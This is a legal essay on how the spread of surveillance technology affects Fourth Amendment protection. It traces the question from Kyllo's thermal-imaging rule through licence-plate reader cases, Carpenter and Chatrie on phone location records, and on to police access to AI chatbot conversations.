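Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Growing marijuana indoors usually takes powerful lamps, which give off heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, two agents in a car across the street pointed a thermal imager, a device that displays differences in surface heat, at the building. Within a few minutes they saw that the garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the home, and that the home was warmer than its neighbours. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills. Agents found more than 100 plants.

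In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the government's argument that the imager detected only heat on the outside of the walls. He pointed out that the microphone in *Katz* had also picked up only sound that reached the outside of the booth. Under his rule, police conduct a search when they use "a device that is not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could previously have learned only by physically entering.

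Scalia said that this rule would preserve "that degree of privacy against government that existed" when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791. The condition about general public use fits poorly with that aim, because it lets protection shrink as a device becomes more common. Nobody in 1791 could measure the heat of a garage wall from the street, however many thermal imagers manufacturers sell today.

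In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy would probably grow as intrusive equipment became easier to get. He also doubted that it favoured Kyllo, since manufacturers had already made thousands of similar imagers and anyone could rent one by telephone. Scalia replied in a footnote that Stevens's quarrel was with *Ciraolo*, and he declined to re-examine the factor because he thought thermal imaging was clearly not "routine". He did not say how widely a device must be owned to be in general public use. Since 2014, shops have sold thermal cameras that plug into a smartphone for a few hundred dollars.

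### From rare device to household appliance

A hypothetical example shows how the general-public-use condition works over time. Suppose engineers develop a radio sensor that can detect through a wall how many people are in a room and whether they are asleep, and police point it at a house from the pavement without a warrant.

| | Who owns the sensor | In general public use? | Reveals what once required entry? | Result under Kyllo's rule |
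|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | Laboratories and a few police forces | No | Yes | Search |
| Second decade | One home in ten, mostly to detect falls | Disputed | Yes | Uncertain |
| Third decade | Most homes, built into the smoke alarm | Yes | Yes | The rule no longer makes it a search |

Under the general-public-use test, whether a police scan violates a reasonable expectation of privacy depends on whether other people have bought the sensor for their own reasons. The police do the same thing and learn the same facts about the people inside either way. Buyers need not approve of police using the sensor on a neighbour, or even know that it works through walls.

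A judge in the third decade could still protect the household. Scalia said when a scan is a search, but he did not say that every scan with a common device is lawful, and his footnote left the general-public-use factor open to reconsideration. A judge could also borrow Powell's point from *Ciraolo* and ask whether people commonly use the sensor to look into other people's homes. General public use also does not matter if officers step onto the property. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch, and the state argued that such dogs were a familiar tool. Scalia answered that the age of the tool is irrelevant once there is a physical intrusion. That protection is less useful against sensors that work from the street.

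Judges have already counted the spread of cameras against defendants. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), police used three cameras on utility poles to watch the outside of an Illinois man's house for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, found no search, partly because cameras are in general public use and these showed only what a passer-by could see. The judges expressed unease about where that reasoning led. The First Circuit in Boston split 3–3 a year later in *United States v. Moore-Bush* on whether eight months of similar surveillance was a search. The Congressional Research Service noted that another appeals court upheld the use of a pole camera but warned of what could follow if police combined one with "facial recognition, automated tracking or artificial intelligence".

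### Plate readers and the whole of a person's movements

Licence-plate readers are now the main test of that warning. They record vehicles on roads, so the *Kyllo* rule about homes does not govern them. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in travelling from one place to another. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. That idea had already appeared in concurring opinions in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a GPS tracking case.

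Under this exception, a driver's privacy argument becomes stronger, not weaker, as a city installs more cameras. One camera at a junction records very little, but a camera at every junction could record every trip.

The argument succeeded in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), before the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A private contractor had flown planes over Baltimore that photographed about 90 percent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but analysts could follow a dot back from a crime scene and use other information to identify the person. The contractor kept the images for 45 days. The police had already ended the programme because of mixed results, but they kept some of the data.

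A narrow majority of the full court held that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that looking through this data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The majority accepted that people expect security cameras on city streets and know that an officer might follow them for a while, but found that recording everyone's outdoor movements for 45 days went beyond that "ordinary capacity". In *Ciraolo*, Burger had asked what a passenger glancing down could see, but no passenger could have compiled Baltimore's record, however routine flight had become. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented, arguing that courts should let communities experiment with ways of reducing crime.

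### The Norfolk cameras

The same appeals court now has a case about license plate readers. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, Virginia, which operates 176 cameras supplied by Flock Safety, the largest company in the market. Judge Mark Davis of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia set out the facts in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). More than 5,000 American cities and towns have Flock cameras, according to an advocacy group cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety's License Plate Camera Network*.

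The cameras work day and night and photograph nearly every car that passes in one direction. AI software reads the plate and records the make, type, colour and distinctive features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. An officer can search for a full or partial plate, a description or both, and can receive an alert when a listed car passes. Norfolk generally deletes the data after 21 days, though officers can download and keep images. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times.

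Davis ruled on 27 January 2026 that this was not a search. Since police had never looked up either car, he held that the plaintiffs could challenge the collection and storage of images but not the queries. He still considered what a query could reveal. The 176 cameras stood in 75 clusters across a city of 66 square miles. Over a typical 21-day period, the system read each plaintiff's full plate two or three times a day, although their cars were among the 5 percent it recorded most often. On days with several sightings, these were on average 45 to 50 minutes and about three miles apart. The phone company in *Carpenter* had recorded 30 to 50 times as many locations a day. Davis concluded that the cameras missed far too much to capture the whole of anyone's movements.

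The judge agreed that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but wrote that the answer to when, at least in Norfolk, was "not today". If cameras stood on every successive street corner, the analysis might be closer to that in the GPS case, but he would not rule on systems that did not exist.

Two parts of Davis's reasoning could let the standard shift as cameras become more common. He compared plate readers to security cameras, which the Supreme Court had called conventional in *Carpenter*, but what judges consider conventional depends on what cities have already installed. He also treated a 2025 Virginia statute as some indication that Norfolk's system respected public expectations. The statute set the 21-day limit, restricted out-of-state sharing and limited the purposes of searches. Davis said such a law cannot settle the constitutional question, but his reasoning resembles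 Powell's use of the Bank Secrecy Act in *Miller*.

Another part of the ruling depends on how much work police must do. The plaintiffs argued that officers could combine scattered sightings with other evidence to reconstruct a person's life. Davis replied that the more police work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the cameras themselves can be said to record. That was a fair answer for investigators who have to interview witnesses and collect doorbell footage, but it becomes weaker as software takes over the work. If an AI system can match a partial plate to a dented bumper, add footage from other cameras and infer the route, police can fill the same gaps with almost no effort.

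A historical baseline might not have helped the plaintiffs either. Davis thought watching people at a limited number of checkpoints was more like the outposts and watchtowers of the founding era than like constant tracking.

The drivers appealed, and the Institute for Justice, the public-interest law firm representing them, filed Soyfer and Frommer's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) on 13 April. A week later the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) urged the Fourth Circuit to treat the programme as a search. The appeal was still pending in November, when Crow's Nest summarized a *Virginian-Pilot* report that Norfolk officers had entered a stolen pet and "protestor identification" as reasons for searching the database. Such entries show what the system makes possible, but Davis's ruling on standing leaves queries about other people's cars largely outside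 the case.

In *Chatrie*, decided five months after Davis's ruling, the Supreme Court majority cited *Kyllo* in denying that Fourth Amendment protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". That is a problem for a test that depends on whether cameras have captured enough yet. The city can answer that *Chatrie* concerned phones, which people carry indoors.

### Oklahoma, Alabama and the missing line

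Most judges have ruled as Davis did. In March 2026, Judge Jerry Smith (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that police use of a plate reader to locate Elijah Porter's car was not a search. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) reported that a district court ruled the same way in September, after *Chatrie*.

The first clear break came on 1 October 2026 in *United States v. Kyle*. A deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had searched Flock's national database for Melisa Kyle's car, mainly because it had a California plate. He found more than 50 sightings over a month in several states, stopped and questioned Kyle, and discovered methamphetamine in the car. Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. Smalley (2026) reported in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*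 that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*. The judge conceded that plate readers are less precise than phones, but noted that phones also move through places where anyone can see their owners.

Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, slightly below the rate that Davis found harmless in Norfolk, so the number of data points does not explain why the two judges disagreed. Hill considered what an officer had actually retrieved about one driver, on a whim, from a network that spanned state lines, while Davis considered what one city's cameras could collect.

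*Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis described each record as a snapshot of a car on a public road. Hill had compared the spreading cameras to a fleet of drones over a city, and Lewis answered that a court may not speculate about Flock's future capabilities. Scalia took the opposite view in *Kyllo*, writing that although the imager there was crude, the rule "must take account of more sophisticated systems" already in use or under development.

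Even judges who rule for the police have been uneasy. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), a serial robbery case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese called the question "close and difficult". He doubted whether the same answer would hold once police linked cameras into a larger network or enhanced them with AI. He wrote that such surveillance could go too far at some point, and asked when that would be.

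Orin Kerr, who studied attitudes to curtilage with Kugler, thinks judges will struggle to find that point. In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), Kerr argued that the only coherent positions are that using plate readers on public roads is always a search or never one. A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below the limit. A rule against combining records would be hard to apply, since good detectives have always connected facts. Kerr expects courts to divide sharply between the extremes, and two more appeals courts may soon add to the division. The Fifth Circuit heard another argument on plate readers in October, and *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate reader cameras* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in September that the Seventh Circuit was about to consider Illinois's system.

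### Doorbells and glasses

Plate readers mostly belong to governments, though Norfolk's police can also see images from 43 privately operated Flock cameras. Doorbell cameras belong to households, so the general public use condition matters more for them. Many people own one, so a court following *Tuggle* could easily call the camera itself common, but the AI search that connects thousands of them is newer. In February 2026, Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, advertised Search Party, which uses AI and images from neighbours' cameras to find a lost dog. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, viewers were outraged because the same tool could monitor a whole neighbourhood. Ring replied that camera owners have to agree to each request.

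A judge would have to decide whether to count the camera or the networked search. The camera has been in general public use for years, but the networked search will reach that point when enough households use Search Party. The company can speed this up by including the feature with every doorbell, while people who walk past the cameras have no say in whether either technology comes into general public use.

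Camera glasses with face recognition raise a similar question in places where the law already gives people little protection. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court said that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". But two Harvard students showed in 2024 how easily AI can identify passers-by who would otherwise stay anonymous. They connected Meta's camera glasses to a face-search website and a language model, and could find a stranger's name and address within moments. Americans surveyed in 2023 rated such glasses fairly intrusive. If millions of people wear them anyway, police could argue that an officer's pair shows only what any passer-by might now see, as Burger said of the passenger in the plane. Several American cities have avoided the argument by banning police use of face recognition.

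### Whether courts should wait

Many judges prefer to postpone these questions. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a city had read text messages on a police officer's work pager. The Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding whether the officer could expect privacy, reasoning that courts risk error if they say too much about a technology "before its role in society has become clear". Tokson and Waldman's *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* (2021) calls this the nonintervention principle and argues that it is not neutral, because while judges wait for habits to form, companies that profit from data shape them by designing products that encourage sharing and accustom users to being recorded. Police then use the results without a warrant.

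Tokson and Waldman add that law can shape norms as well as follow them. Early limits on where people could smoke helped to change attitudes to smoking, which made stricter limits possible. Delay also lets police put old equipment to new uses. For example, existing traffic cameras can later be used for face recognition. Courts' habit of comparing new devices with familiar ones makes this easier. In 2008 a federal appeals court allowed agents to monitor a suspect's email and internet traffic because the method resembled the pen register in *Smith v. Maryland*.

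In 2011, Kerr argued that courts should wait until a new technology, its use and its social effects "have stabilized". Judges see a technology through the facts of one case, which are often years old by the time of the ruling, and they may barely understand how it works. Their rule then binds later courts after the technology has changed. *Olmstead* supports this worry, since its rule on wiretapping lasted 39 years, while the telephone became a necessity.

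But *Olmstead* did its harm by letting police listen without a warrant, and waiting to rule leaves them equally free to act without one. An early ruling for privacy has a different drawback, because Norfolk's police have used their cameras to find stolen cars and missing people, often before they could show the probable cause that a warrant requires. Waiting also gives the public time to object, and some people have. More than 100 local governments have paused or ended Flock contracts, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock, listed by Crow's Nest.

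Tokson and Waldman suggest giving precedents about new technology less binding force, so that judges could rule early and revise later. This would do more to answer Kerr's objection than to help drivers in a city like Norfolk, because someone would have to bring a new lawsuit each time the camera network grew and prove that the latest expansion had made its use a search.

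## Phone location records: Carpenter and Chatrie

In the camera cases, judges have mostly counted a technology's spread in favour of the police. But in *Riley v. California* (2014), *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a majority of the Supreme Court treated the fact that almost everyone has a mobile phone as a reason to protect the records it creates. Stewart had reasoned in much the same way about public telephones in *Katz*.

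### From a beeper to a phone

In *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case about privacy on public roads, police used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, but they still had to tail it. The defendant warned that a ruling for the police would let them track anyone in the country. The Supreme Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever made that possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that police conduct a search when they use a beeper to learn whether something or someone is inside a private home.

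In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for four weeks. A majority ruled against them because attaching the device was a physical trespass. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that such long tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito explained that following someone for weeks used to be so difficult and costly that police rarely did it, so people expected that nobody would, or could, secretly record every movement of their car.

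That expectation depended on the cost of surveillance, which was falling. Alito wrote in the same opinion that the *Katz* test is partly circular, that technology can change what the public expects, and that people who dislike losing privacy may come to accept the loss as inevitable. He suggested that legislation might be the best answer, and he returned to that idea in *Chatrie*.

*Riley*, the ruling that Kugler and Strahilevitz built their surveys around, dealt with searches of a phone's contents. Police may usually search whatever an arrested person is carrying, such as a handbag, without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, refused to extend that rule to phones because they hold "vast quantities of personal information". He remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for a feature of human anatomy. Pew Research Center surveys found that 56 percent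 of Americans owned a smartphone in 2013 and 91 percent in 2025. Under *Kyllo*'s general-public-use condition, similar growth in ownership of thermal imagers would have weakened protection against them.

### Carpenter's two grounds

A phone regularly connects to nearby antennas, called cell sites, and the carrier records the time and site of each connection. Police investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack stores obtained these records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. One carrier handed over 127 days of data, and police ordered seven days from another. The records showed that Carpenter's phone was near the robberies when they happened.

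The government relied on the third-party doctrine because Carpenter's carriers held the records. Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, gave two reasons for not applying it. The first was how much the records revealed. People leave their cars but carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carriers also keep records on all their customers, so police can trace the past movements of someone they had no reason to watch at the time. Roberts saw "a world of difference" between these location records and the dialled numbers in *Smith* or the bank records in *Miller*.

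The second reason was that people have little choice. Roberts called phones "indispensable to participation in modern society", and a person who uses one can hardly avoid leaving a trail of locations. He concluded that users do not share this information in the normal sense of the word. Brennan had made nearly the same argument about bank accounts in his *Miller* dissent, and Marshall had made it about telephones in his *Smith* dissent.

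The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith* in *Carpenter*, which makes the decision hard to explain fully. The law professor Daniel Solove, on TeachPrivacy (2026), objected that banks and telephones were already indispensable in the 1970s, and that people were not freely sharing their data with those companies either. If he is right, lack of choice cannot by itself distinguish *Carpenter* from *Miller*, and the difference must be how much the records reveal. But card payments now show which doctors people visit and which causes they support. Roberts called his decision narrow and left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

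Both grounds in Carpenter tend to strengthen protection over time. As tracking becomes more precise, the records reveal more, and as people rely more on phones, they have less choice about creating those records. The majority also measured privacy against what police could do before the digital age, so later improvements in tracking did not lower the standard.

### The geofence in Midlothian

On 20 May 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and security cameras showed that he had approached from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently while talking on a phone, but officers could not identify him. In June they applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data about phones inside a virtual boundary around a crime scene. In *Carpenter*, police had used location records to trace a known suspect's movements, whereas the Midlothian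 officers wanted the records to find out who had been near the credit union.

Police sent the geofence warrant to Google, which ran a service called Location History. Once a user turned it on, it recorded the phone's position about every two minutes, even when no Google app was open and even if the user had deleted the app that first offered it. More than 500 million people worldwide had enabled it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

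The magistrate approved a procedure with three steps, which Google had developed with law enforcement officials:

1. Google listed, without names, the users whom its records placed within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19.
2. Officers narrowed the list to nine. Google provided those users' movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., including places outside the boundary.
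3. Officers narrowed the list to three, and Google gave them the names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighbourhood immediately after leaving the bank.

The warrant gave officers almost no guidance on choosing the nine or the three. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote in a separate opinion that the officers had first asked for the additional data on all 19 people and had narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Police also saw trips that three of the nine had made to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

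Chatrie's lawyers asked the trial judge to exclude the data. The judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A Fourth Circuit panel found that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court then split 7–7 on whether there had been a search.

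On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in Chatrie that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on reasonable expectations of privacy and had a bare majority of five, with Roberts, Sotomayor, Jackson and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joining her. Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as Chatrie's property.

| | Carpenter (2018) | Chatrie (2026) |
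|---|---|---|
| Who held the records | Wireless carriers | Google |
| How the phone created them | Automatically, by connecting to cell sites | After the user turned on a feature |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres, with an estimate of which floor |
| Average locations recorded each day | 101 | 720 |
| Period in question | At least seven days | Two hours |
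| Did police already have a suspect? | Yes | No |
| Vote | 5–4 | 6–3 |

Recording a phone's location every two minutes produces 720 locations a day but only about 60 in two hours, fewer than Carpenter's carrier recorded in a single day. The government therefore argued that records from such a short period revealed little and that police should not need a warrant for them.

Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can be deeply private. Officers using Location History can also choose which hours to search, such as those of a political rally, and see who attended. She also thought a grace period would be unworkable, because an officer allowed six hours without a warrant might request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Her answer fits a geofence particularly well, because a short period does little to protect people when police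 can pick it afterwards from a complete record.

### The 80 percent argument

The government also argued that people may have to carry a phone but do not have to use Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on. At oral argument, the government's lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of active account holders had done so. The lawyer also noted that only about 90 percent of people have a mobile phone, so even a phone is not strictly necessary.

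Under this approach, protection would depend on how many people use a feature. Suppose judges considered a feature unavoidable only once 60 percent of users had adopted it. If 33 percent use it in its first year, 65 percent in its fifth and 50 percent in its ninth, someone who leaves it on throughout would lack protection at first, gain it, and then lose it again, even though the phone would record the same facts about them each time.

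Kagan raised this problem herself, asking whether people would lose protection if a highly popular feature "became less so over time". She also asked what percentage would be enough, whether it would matter if nearly everyone in one age group used a feature that few others did, and whether judges should count only Google's service or all similar services. Neither a user nor a police officer could know the answers in advance. She concluded that the government's approach was "on the wrong track".

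She had two further replies, which differ in how well they would last. The first concerned Google's conduct. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their movements, or that it might give the data to the government. This reply depends on the wording of Google's screens, so a company that explained everything clearly could weaken it. It was already weaker for iPhone owners, who did not receive the warning.

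Kagan's second reply would hold even if the notices were better. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves some choice beyond switching it on, and sending an email, uploading a photo or adding a calendar entry also places private material on a company's servers. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* likewise warned that the government's argument could have extended to email, calendars and documents. Kagan thought it made no sense to protect carrying a phone but not using it, since people carry smartphones to use what is on them. In her view, they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

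Under that rule, a single feature could become less popular without affecting the result, but the rule still depends on how common phones are. Kagan's conclusion that using phones was not a free choice depended on their being indispensable, and "ordinary" refers to common practice. If people replaced phones with several specialized devices, judges would have to reconsider which devices modern life requires. But such a change would probably take years and be easy for judges to notice.

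### Alito's dissent

Alito thought the case should have come out the same way as *Miller*. Chatrie had agreed to let Google use his location data for its own purposes, including advertising, in return for a service he wanted. Google also told users it could share the data with law enforcement. Alito compared him to a traveller who lets a travel agency keep a detailed record of his trips in exchange for advice. For at least the first century of American history, he wrote, the traveller could not have objected on Fourth Amendment grounds to a grand jury's demand for the agency's records.

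This argument about voluntariness is serious because a person cannot use a mobile phone without creating cell-site records, whereas most Google account holders apparently managed without Location History. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who said she had no quarrel with *Carpenter*, dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his movements in public. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, also argued that *Carpenter* did not help someone who had chosen to turn the feature on. However, he advised the justices not to rely on the shortness of the period, which was another part of the government's case.

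The argument's weakness is that it treats a click as an informed decision about police access. People who accept a company's terms are usually trying to get an app working, and in 2019 most users did not know that police could obtain their location through a geofence warrant. If courts relied on the terms, companies could also change constitutional protection by rewriting them. National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) observed that the terms might matter more under Gorsuch's property approach because they help to show who controls the data.

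Alito also argued that legislatures have the main responsibility for regulating new investigative technology, and that judges should hesitate to add constitutional rules to a reasonable scheme. A legislature can set exact time limits, restrict how long police keep data, and amend the rules when technology changes. The Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the robbery, when Google had already moved Location History onto users' devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. But deference is a stronger argument when a legislature has acted, and the schemes Alito cited as ones the Court had upheld concerned building inspections, DNA collection and car-dismantling businesses, not phone location. In this investigation, the officers narrowed their request because Google insisted.

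Alito's last objection was that *Carpenter* had depended on the near-universal use of phones, whereas the majority now required a warrant "regardless of how widespread a technology is". In his view, all that now mattered was whether police could easily obtain location information with technology that did not exist in an earlier age. No other justice joined this part of the dissent.

Alito overstated the change, since Kagan still relied on the place of phones in daily life. If he was right, though, the new rule would be less likely to change over time than the old one. Police could not defend a tracking method by showing that it had become common, because judges would compare it with what officers could do before it existed. But nobody has drawn that historical line precisely. The majority did not answer Alito's question about whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases,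 Google searches or Venmo payments, which earlier officers could not easily have collected either.

### Depending on a technology and being exposed to it

The spread of phones affects privacy differently from the spread of thermal imagers. Someone who needs a phone to work, travel and keep in touch has little choice about the records it creates, which makes disclosing them less voluntary. Someone whose home an officer scans with a thermal imager does not use the device at all. Its popularity matters only because it makes the scan easier to predict, so the surveillance may come to seem expected.

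This distinction explains why *Carpenter* and *Kyllo* point in opposite directions, but some technologies fit both descriptions. Many Americans cannot get to work without a car, and the law requires them to display a licence plate. Drivers arguably have less choice about showing their plates than Chatrie had about using Location History. If judges extended the argument about dependence to cars, they would have a reason to protect plate records, but under *Knotts* they treat a driver's movements as voluntarily shown to the public.

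A person who relies on AI glasses to read signs or recognize colleagues could argue, by analogy with *Chatrie*, that the glasses' records deserve protection from the police. Passers-by cannot make that argument, because they did not choose the glasses and do not depend on them. Wider use of the glasses strengthens the wearer's claim to privacy and weakens that of passers-by.

### Optional AI features

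Companies often introduce AI as an optional feature of a product people already use, the way Google offered Location History. Kagan's refusal to count users feature by feature should help people who turn such features on. But her holding covers only location information, and her broader reasoning fits some AI products better than others. The table applies that reasoning to four hypothetical features.

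| Optional feature | In favour of protection | Against protection |
|---|---|---|
| A phone's map app uses AI to predict the next trip from past ones | The company stores a history of the phone's location | The prediction itself might count as the company's own product |
| A phone's photo app uses AI to label faces and places | Kagan named photos among the things users regard as their own | Users did not write the labels and may not know about them |
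| A meeting assistant on a work laptop records and summarizes calls | Employees may be unable to refuse it | The employer controls the notes, and no phone is involved |
| A pendant records its wearer's conversations all day | The recordings reveal more than a list of locations | Few people own one, and nobody needs it for daily life |

The map app is the easiest case. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) considered a request to Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations to find nearby shops and take orders, and concluded that police would normally need a warrant. Adding AI to such an app would not make the location records less revealing. A prediction is a harder case, since police might ask only for the company's estimate of where someone would be on Friday evening. But if the estimate comes from the person's location history, leaving it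 unprotected would let police obtain the substance of the records without asking for them.

For the photo app, the best argument is Kagan's description of Location History as a kind of journal that users consult and edit. She listed emails, documents, photographs and calendars as similar private materials, even when Google stores them. Solove drew three possible limits on the third-party doctrine from the opinion, including that the doctrine may not apply when people regard the data as their own. That limit is harder to apply to AI-generated labels, because a user may regard a holiday photo as private property without knowing that software has attached a friend's name and a clinic's address to it.

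The meeting assistant and the pendant show how much *Chatrie* depends on phones. An employee who must use the assistant has even less choice than Chatrie had, and the pendant reveals more than his location did. But Kagan relied on the special place of smartphones in daily life, which neither product has. A judge could extend the principle to any device that people must use, or confine it to phones. Confining it would leave the records of new AI devices exposed in their early years, when few people own them. Companies could also affect the result by building the same recorder into a phone. It is also unclear whether the principle covers a chatbot opened as a phone app.

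### Lower courts since June, and the remand

Judges have applied *Chatrie* most readily to searches that begin with a place or a database instead of a suspect. In August, according to Smalley, a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling that cell tower dumps are unconstitutional. In a tower dump, police obtain the records of every phone that connected to a given antenna at a given time. The judge considered these general warrants, which let police search widely without naming a suspect. The ruling goes beyond *Chatrie*, whose majority declined to say whether any geofence warrant could be valid. But the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Mississippi, had already ruled against geofence warrants on the same ground.

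How *Chatrie* applies to licence-plate readers is less certain. Judge Hill in Oklahoma relied on it because Flock's database, like Google's, covers everyone and lets police look back in time. But Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, where plate readers also operate.

On 10 November, Tokson (2026) argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state decisions indicated that plate readers were unconstitutional. About two weeks later, Judge Lewis ruled for the police in Alabama, so it is too soon to call Hill's decision a turning point.

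Just Security pointed out that *Chatrie* also does not address whether the government may buy information from data brokers, as private companies do. If it may, police could sometimes buy location records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

Chatrie's case went back to the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether the warrant was valid. His lawyers had argued that the first step alone required Google to search the records of every Location History user, like opening all the safe-deposit boxes in a bank to find one with contraband. They also objected that officers, not a magistrate, chose which users to examine further. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reported that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors had urged the court to find the warrant too broad. By 20 October, the Fourth Circuit had scheduled argument,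 according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

Even if the judges agree with him, Chatrie will probably not benefit. Under the good-faith exception, courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant, even if the warrant is later found invalid. Most of the Fourth Circuit's judges had already applied that exception to him, so Alito called the Supreme Court's opinion advisory. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider the exception in light of the new ruling. Carpenter lost his case because of the same exception after winning his 2018 privacy decision.

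## Conversations with AI chatbots

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* covers records of where a phone has been, but it leaves open whether police need a warrant for what someone types into a chatbot. Chats often reveal more than location records. Location records may show that a person visited a clinic, but a chat may contain the diagnosis and the person's reasons for hiding it.

Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reported that The Washington Post had identified at least 12 American cases over two years in which conversations with chatbots served as evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors in an arson case connected with the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles allege that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Police sometimes find such conversations on a suspect's phone, which they generally need a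 warrant to search under *Riley*. The law is less clear when police request the conversations from the AI company.

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal ruling on whether chatbot users have a reasonable expectation of privacy. A government lawyer could argue that users expect no privacy from the company and so can expect none from the police, because they accept terms that let the company store and analyse what they type, and reviewers read some of it. Recent cases suggest that users do have a reasonable expectation of privacy, but some of the arguments in their favour depend on how companies run their services.

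### What companies keep, read and disclose

The rules on keeping conversations and using them to train models differ by product and by setting. According to the New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it can keep conversations for up to five years if users do not opt out of training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also lets consumers opt out. Neither company trains on its business customers' data by default, and Anthropic offers commercial customers an option under which it discards their text as soon as it has produced a reply. Someone who uses the same model at home and at work may therefore have their personal conversations kept for years while their work conversations are not kept at all.

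Storing a conversation puts an individual user at more risk than training a model on it. The Bar Association explains that a model is very unlikely to memorize a message that appears only once in its training data, let alone link it to the person who wrote it. Police ask for the company's log, which may hold the exact words alongside the user's account details.

Companies also read some conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes how automated classifiers flag alarming conversations and pass some to human reviewers, after which the company decides whether to alert the police. Outsiders know almost nothing about the criteria, the number of referrals or the error rates. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain a company that contacts the police on its own initiative, so a user could have a strong constitutional argument that police need a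 warrant and still lose privacy this way. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

When police request a user's conversations, company policies vary. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that OpenAI discloses the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy that mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The digital rights group EFF wrote that Anthropic could be more precise about its position.

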